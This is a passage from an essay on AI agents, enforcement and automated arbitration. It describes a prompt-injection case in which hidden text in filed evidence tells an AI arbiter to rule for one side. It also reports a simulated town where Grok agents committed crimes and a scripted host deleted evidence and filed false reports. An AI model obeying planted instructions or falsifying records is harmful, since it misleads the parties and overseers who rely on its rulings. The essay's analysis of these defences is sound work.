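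A single line of instructions changed the experts' behaviour far more than the rules did. With no rules, experts told to care only about fairness undertreated 2 per cent of big faults, while those with no stated goal undertreated almost all of them. Ng and Shen also report a more general result from *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (2026), where Huang and colleagues prove that when contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can bring selfish agents to the best joint result. Agents that give weight to the group's welfare can close the gap.

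However, someone has to want to deploy fair agents. With no rules, fair experts earned about nothing per round, while experts with no stated goal earned 2.04. When experts had to charge for the repair they did, fair experts earned 0.85 and those with no stated goal earned 0.69. These figures come from separate markets, so they don't show which type would earn more in direct competition. But they suggest that enforcing the provable part of a deal can reduce the earnings an agent gives up by being fair about the rest, which would be a form of crowding in.

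### Which kinds of crowding out could affect AI agents?

The fallback effect depends only on incentives, so it could affect any agent that weighs the gain from cheating against the value of the relationship. *CoopEval* could not detect this effect because its mediators and contracts covered single games, with no relationship to damage. Ng and Shen's market had lasting relationships, but each mechanism changed too many things at once to isolate the effect.

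An experimenter could test this directly and inexpensively by giving pairs of language models the payoffs from the earlier example, with g = 20 and δ = 0.7, adding the arbiter that takes back half the gain, and checking whether cooperation falls when the fallback rises from 2 to 8. If it didn't, the models would be either worse at the arithmetic than the theory requires or more inclined to cooperate than it assumes.

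An agent may learn less about a partner whose good conduct an enforcer guarantees, even if the agent has no feelings. When Tewolde and colleagues had another model classify the agents' stated reasons, judgements about a partner's trustworthiness were common when agents interacted repeatedly or had reputations, but barely appeared when they had mediators or contracts. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but we would expect this pattern if agents stop considering whom they can trust once cooperation is enforced. AI agents may be able to learn about a partner in a way that people can't. The pump maker could privately test the foundry's model in thousands of simulated deals, provided it knew which model and instructions the foundry used.

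Resentment at being controlled, and the guilt that a fine can relieve, both require something like social preferences. A GPT-5.1 expert with no stated goal has little voluntary honesty to lose through either, but one instructed to be fair has a great deal, and might decide that a fine settles the matter. It has also learned from human writing, in which people often resent being controlled. *CoopEval* found almost no appeals to social norms or equal outcomes in the agents' reasons, but those agents were told to maximise their own points, so the finding is weak evidence about agents with kinder instructions.

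Enforcement could also change which agents firms choose to use. GPT-4o was the only model in *CoopEval* that often cooperated with no mechanism. It also earned the least under mediators and contracts, so firms choosing agents by their results would drop it. If the enforcer later failed, the remaining agents would be ones that cheat without enforcement. This resembles the theory of Bohnet and colleagues, in which honest people lose out under middling enforcement, but GPT-4o probably lost out for a reason other than honesty. It sometimes worked out the best move and then chose partly at random to stay unpredictable, so some of its cooperation may have been accidental.

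### Taking the arbiter away

None of these experiments with language models removes an arbiter after the agents have adapted to it. The closest test, in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), used much simpler learning programs. Pairs of these programs played a game 4,000 times while a planning program handed out extra rewards and punishments, then another 4,000 times with the planner switched off. The table shows the chance that both players cooperated at the end.

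| | Never had a planner | With the planner | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation collapsed because each player again did better by cheating. It survived in the stag hunt, where neither player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. The planner only had to get the pair started. In every game, the programs ended up at least as cooperative as pairs that had never had a planner, so this is no evidence of lasting crowding out. But each program could adjust only its own probability of cooperating, so it had no memory of its partner and no way to develop trust or resentment.

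A proper test could borrow the design that Gächter and colleagues used with people. Some pairs of language-model agents would trade for 40 rounds with no arbiter. Others would have an arbiter for the first 20 rounds, and a third set would have one only in rounds 11 to 20. The arbiter should be able to prove only part of what each side does, and some deliveries should fail by accident. The experimenter could compare how much care the agents take in the last 20 rounds over things the arbiter could not have proved, and how often they forgive.

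The fallback effect should end when the arbiter leaves, because all the pairs then face the same incentives. If pairs that had an arbiter still cooperated less than the others, enforcement must have changed what they believed or wanted, or kept them from learning to cooperate. With AI agents, an experimenter can separate these explanations in a way that is impossible with people. She could give a fresh agent the record of 20 enforced rounds with every mention of the arbiter deleted. If that agent trusted its partner more than an agent shown the full record did, the second agent must have discounted good conduct that it thought was forced.

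Experiments would also need to account for memory. Unlike a person, who carries habits from one job to the next, a language model starts each session afresh unless it has notes, a record of earlier rounds or further training. The agents in *CoopEval* saw only the previous three rounds, so if an arbiter had been removed, they would soon have had no record of it. Experimenters should therefore also train some models on thousands of enforced deals, wipe their records, and test them with new partners and no arbiter. They would need many runs with several models, because the error in a single run of a market can be larger than the effect they are looking for.

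## Could the parties trust an automated arbiter?

Firms that use an automated arbiter need less trust in each other, but they have to trust the arbiter and whoever runs it. Trusting the arbiter seems reasonable in simple disputes over documents, as long as a person can correct a bad ruling. It is much riskier if one side runs the arbiter or can hide instructions for it in the evidence. The main service available in 2026 is cautious and far from giving the pump maker a five-dollar ruling by evening.

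### What the existing services offer

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) govern its AI Arbitrator, which opened in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. The claimant pays $2,500 to file. If the other side agrees to the procedure, both parties submit arguments and evidence and can correct the AI's summaries. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the association's list and drafts an award with brief reasons. The human can approve, edit or rewrite the draft, and signs the final version.

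The winner can have a court enter the award as a judgment, unless the parties agreed at the start that the award would be only advice. The arbitrator can later correct a slip such as a wrong sum, but can't reconsider the decision.

The fee covers the human arbitrator's pay, so it can't fall to a few dollars while a person reviews every case. IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, lists a 2024 flat rate of $1,750 for a human arbitrator in the association's fast-track construction cases, plus a separate filing fee. The procedure isn't instant either, because the response and each of the three rounds of submissions can take up to ten business days. Parties who use all that time wait eight weeks before the AI drafts an award, however fast the model is.

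The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent and cases that end 20 to 25 per cent sooner. But in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the association says the tool can cut a case from 60 to 75 days to 30 to 45, whereas a cut of 20 to 25 per cent would leave about 45 to 60 days. Neither estimate of the time saved can be based on much experience, because the service had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review, *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

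The start-up Fortuna Arbitration has offered a private court with an "AI judge" called Arbitrus. In Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise*, the founders said that ordinary arbitration costs too much for small claims. Their own flat fee was $10,000, which would still be too much for a claim over a nine-day delay. The founders, who were selling the product, also said that Arbitrus would decide more cases correctly than human arbitrators and that it had invented no sources in their research.

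Public and semi-public systems have gone further with simple debts. *Forced Robot Arbitration* (Horton, 2024) describes a Chinese system called Xiaozhi that settled a lending dispute in thirty minutes in 2019. It handles debt cases with the parties' consent and under human oversight. An online private court in the Netherlands automated judgments against borrowers who did not respond. These cases involve fixed sums and simple proof, so they provide little evidence of how an AI would judge careless work in a foundry.

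### When a court throws out the award

A court may refuse to uphold an award if the human arbitrator left too much of the decision to an AI. In the Superior Court of Quebec's *Judgment on a Motion to Set Aside an Arbitral Award* (2026), a health centre and an association of care providers challenged an award in their dispute with a public health authority. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court rejected their argument that the arbitrator had got the law wrong, because an error of law is no ground for annulling an award. But it agreed that he had handed part of his decision to an AI, and annulled the award for that reason.

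A state court annulled an award in which the arbitrator had relied on legal sources that an AI had made up. The court concluded that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power", according to *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026). This seems to be the first time a state court has annulled an award written with AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. The court did not object to all use of AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that an award may stand if the AI's part in it was minor or secondary.

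Under this ruling, a court can annul an award if the arbitrator relied on an imaginary statute, but not if the arbitrator misread a real one. Courts therefore protect the parties much better from an arbitrator who doesn't personally decide the case than from one who decides it badly. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without glaring signs such as invented cases. Those signs will become rarer as models invent fewer sources, so arbitrators who leave the decision to AI will become harder to catch.

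The same problem affects the American Arbitration Association's human reviewers. The parties never see the AI's draft, so they can't easily tell from an award whether its reviewer was careful or approves every draft after a quick look. The association could publish how often its arbitrators change the AI's conclusions, but a low figure might mean good drafts or lazy reviewers. It could tell these apart by occasionally giving reviewers a draft with a deliberate mistake and counting how many notice.

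The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who didn't. Their greater trust may not be good evidence that AI deserves it. They may have learned that it works, but people who already trust a tool are also more likely to use it.

### How a machine judge can go wrong

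An AI arbiter can agree with human arbitrators for bad reasons, so comparing their rulings, the obvious test, is not enough. Horton describes a 2011 experiment in which researchers trained a program on 2,270 patent lawsuits. The program then correctly predicted the results of 64 per cent of another 973 from details such as the names of the parties, law firms and judges, without considering the legal issues. The experiment long predates today's language models, but a modern arbiter trained on past awards could also learn that certain law firms tend to win.

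The cotton trade's Board of Appeals guards against this by removing the parties' names. An AI allows a stricter check because it can judge the same case again with no memory of the first time. The parties could swap the names, reverse the order of the two submissions, or have someone rewrite one of them in plainer language. If the ruling changes, it depended on something that should not matter. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so even an identical file can produce different rulings. If 52 of 100 runs favour the foundry and 48 favour the pump maker, the parties should know that before one of them pays.

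A party can also hide instructions to the arbiter in its evidence. Suppose the foundry files a delivery log containing a line of tiny white text that tells any AI reader to rule for the foundry. A human arbitrator would miss the line or treat it as proof of fraud, but a language model reads it along with everything else and may obey it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites research in which attackers got past twelve recent defences against planted instructions and similar tricks, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. That research tested general defences, not arbiters, but an arbiter is a tempting target because one side always gains from fooling it.

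One precaution is to limit what a fooled model can do. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe a rule from Meta for AI agents that work without supervision. Such an agent may have at most two of these: access to private data, exposure to untrusted material, and the power to change anything or communicate with outsiders. An arbiter that reads both firms' confidential files, weighs their evidence and pays out of escrow has all three. If a person had to approve each payment, the arbiter would satisfy the rule. A party could still fool it into a wrong ruling, though, because it has to read what the parties send to judge their dispute.

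### Many arbiters, one model

A firm that doubts a ruling might ask a second service for its opinion, but this helps less if both services run on the same model. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a study by the AI company Anthropic which found that agents built on the same model make similar choices, so one poor decision tends to repeat across many of them. If the model misreads a common clause about late delivery, every service that uses it may make the same mistake.

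Suppose a single review is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and a panel decides by majority. The table compares reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated with copies of one model that have half their mistakes in common. In the last column, every copy gets the same 5 per cent of cases wrong, and the rest of the mistakes are random.

| Size of panel | Wrong rulings, unrelated mistakes | Wrong rulings, half of mistakes shared |
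|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Adding more copies of the same model reduces random mistakes but doesn't correct the mistakes that all the copies share. It may even do harm, since nine matching opinions look convincing. Arbitrus's founders said they used several models to check one another's sources, which helps to the extent that those models fail on different cases. In Forethought's sketch, the first level of appeal is a deeper automated review. That review should also run on a different model.

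If a widely used model misunderstands a clause, a firm that discovers the mistake can also exploit it by writing the clause into thousands of contracts. A human arbitrator's misunderstanding affects only his own cases, and a firm usually can't be sure he will hear its dispute.

### When one side runs the court

An accurate arbiter is no use to the foundry if the pump maker can control its findings. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this in a simulated town of ten AI agents, which they ran 79 times across four studies. Every agent used a Grok model, which the researchers chose because a town of Grok agents in an earlier simulation, Emergence World, had turned violent and lost all ten agents within four days. The agents could move around, talk, work and vote, but they could also punch, intimidate, steal or set fire to buildings.

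The experiment also tested the CoordX protocol, in which every party holds a copy of a shared record of signed actions. Two of the three authors designed the protocol, and all three designed the rules that determine which entries are valid. They published their plans before each study and released every run, so they could not drop bad results unnoticed, but they chose the problems used to test their own system.

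When the system blocked every attempted crime, no crimes took place. Similarly, the marketplace with a delegated mediator did better by preventing cheating than by punishing it. Signing actions without enforcing the rules made little difference. The third study let crimes happen and allowed agents to report them from anywhere. It compared proof from witnesses with proof from the shared record, with five runs of each.

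| | Witnesses | Shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proved | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Crimes by agents other than the worst offender | 28 | 11 |

The jump from 42 to 92 per cent mostly reflects how the researchers designed the study. Genuine reports that relied on witnesses succeeded at random, at rates taken from Australian crime statistics, whereas the record proved every genuine report. The agents' response to sanctions is more informative. Those that received a sanction typically committed another crime within one game hour. A single agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Anchor had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated each report as more conflict.

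The penalties were also too weak to deter intimidation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proved. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points even if every report was proved. They would have had to report more than 80/210, or 38 per cent, for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. Reporting was also dangerous, since offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

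The other agents committed fewer crimes when the shared record supplied the proof. Their instructions also told them that a reported crime was always proved, so they may have been responding to that statement. Anchor's behaviour matters less for firms than for a town of independent agents, because a foundry that loses money on its agent's breaches can rewrite the agent's instructions or replace the agent.

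In the last study, the agents belonged to three organisations. One, which included Anchor, ran the platform, kept the only log and judged every complaint. Sometimes it was honest, and sometimes the researchers' script made it let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports against others. The researchers then repeated these abuses with a shared record, where an organisation had no say over its own agents' actions or complaints unless the others confirmed them.

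| | Crimes by the host's agents | Agents' complaints proved | False reports proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | none needed | none filed |
| Dishonest host | 71 | 0 of 42 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, same tricks | 0 | none needed | 0 of 55 |

These results follow from the script, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. They mainly wanted to see how the victims would react, and expected them to stop complaining or retaliate. Instead, agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host had upheld none. No agent proposed expelling a member of the dishonest organisation.

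In the law merchant model, a judge stays honest partly because he would lose customers by cheating them. These agents would not have helped discipline such a judge. But they had only two days and no rival court, and had been falsely told in their instructions that reported crimes were proved. Firms that lost case after case might become suspicious sooner.

A shared record also has limits as an arbiter. In the experiment, every organisation except the accused's had to confirm a crime. If the pump maker and the foundry used that rule between just the two of them, whichever complained would also be the judge, so they would need an outsider to keep a third copy. A signature on a delivery note also doesn't prove that the delivery happened, only who wrote the note. The record can settle disputes about what each agent did on the system, but not about how carefully anyone checked the castings.

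### An AI that only mediates

The parties need less trust in a mediator than in an arbiter, because they can reject a mediator's suggestions. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey, and the language model GPT-4o played the buyer. The two had to settle a refund, the bad reviews they had written about each other, and whether anyone would apologise. Some pairs had an AI mediator running on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none.

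The talks broke down in 47 per cent of disputes with the AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance. The AI did seem to calm people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sellers' negative emotion fell on average from 0.24 just before its messages to 0.18 just after, with no significant fall in the other two groups. However, the emotions were scored by another language model, whose scores matched human ratings moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear.

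The AI mediator also suggested trade-offs more often, at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. For example, it might propose that the buyer return the jersey for a refund and that both sides then update their reviews. When the two sides cared about different things, pairs with the AI mediator tended to reach deals worth more in total, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities, which real disputants might hide.

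Trained mediators would probably have done better than the novices. The sellers learned only afterwards that the buyer was an AI, and they were not going to deal with it again, so the experiment can't show whether a calmer argument makes two firms more willing to work together. It does suggest that the foundry and the pump maker would lose little by trying an AI mediator first. The American Arbitration Association's rules already let parties pause a case for 30 days to try mediation or settle it themselves.

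### Can a company impose a robot arbitrator?

The foundry and the pump maker can choose their arbiter together, but a customer who clicks "accept" on a phone company's terms has much less choice. Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, expects AI adjudication to spread through contracts like these. Many companies already require customers and workers to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. One study Horton cites found such clauses in the consumer contracts of 81 of the hundred largest American companies.

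Companies have a strong reason to automate arbitration. Since 2019, lawyers have filed thousands of individual claims against a company at once, leaving it with millions of dollars in arbitration fees. An AI arbiter would reduce those fees to very little. Horton worries that a company with thousands of cases could learn how to win before the program, while each customer faces it only once. The company may also choose the arbitration service, which gives the service a reason to please the company.

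Horton argues that American federal law does not oblige courts to enforce these clauses. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce agreements to settle disputes "by arbitration", and Horton concludes from the Act's text, structure and history that arbitration means a decision by a person. On that reading, each state could decide whether to allow AI arbitration. Horton prefers this to a national ban or blanket approval because nobody yet knows how the system would work in practice. A company might reply that arbitration is a procedure, regardless of who or what carries it out. The American Arbitration Association's service probably qualifies even under Horton's definition because a person signs each award, unless that person merely approves what the AI wrote.

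The association also avoids the problem of imposed arbitration by requiring consent from both sides. A party that receives a claim can refuse the AI procedure, and a case already bound for the association then goes to ordinary arbitration. This protects a customer much better than an arbitration clause she never read. But a foundry that owes money can also use the refusal to delay payment. Consent at signing seems enough between firms of similar strength, though customers and workers have a better case for a second chance to refuse when a claim arrives.

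Outsiders would still need to audit the arbiter, because consent doesn't make it accurate. The association says its own AI Governance Committee oversees the tool. An independent auditor could go further by swapping names, planting instructions and checking whether human reviewers catch flawed drafts. A customer could rely on those results without understanding how the model works.

She would also want a human to hear her appeal. A former judge, commenting on a post by ACR-GNY (2025), a New York association for people who work in dispute resolution, suggested allowing an appeal to a live arbitrator. Anyone who appealed and got much the same result would pay all the costs. Suppose a human review costs $2,000. A firm that could recover $5,000 should appeal if it thinks its chance of success is above 2,000/7,000, or 29 per cent, which seems about right for discouraging hopeless appeals. But a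 customer who could recover $300 would need a chance above 87 per cent, so she would rarely have reason to appeal.

A company that imposes an AI arbiter could pay for humans to review a random sample of small rulings. If a reviewer finds that the model has misread a standard clause, it has probably made the same mistake in many other cases. The arbitration service could then search its files and reopen every case that depended on that clause, including those of customers who never thought of appealing. Sampling would be a poor remedy for mistakes by human arbitrators, because each makes different ones.
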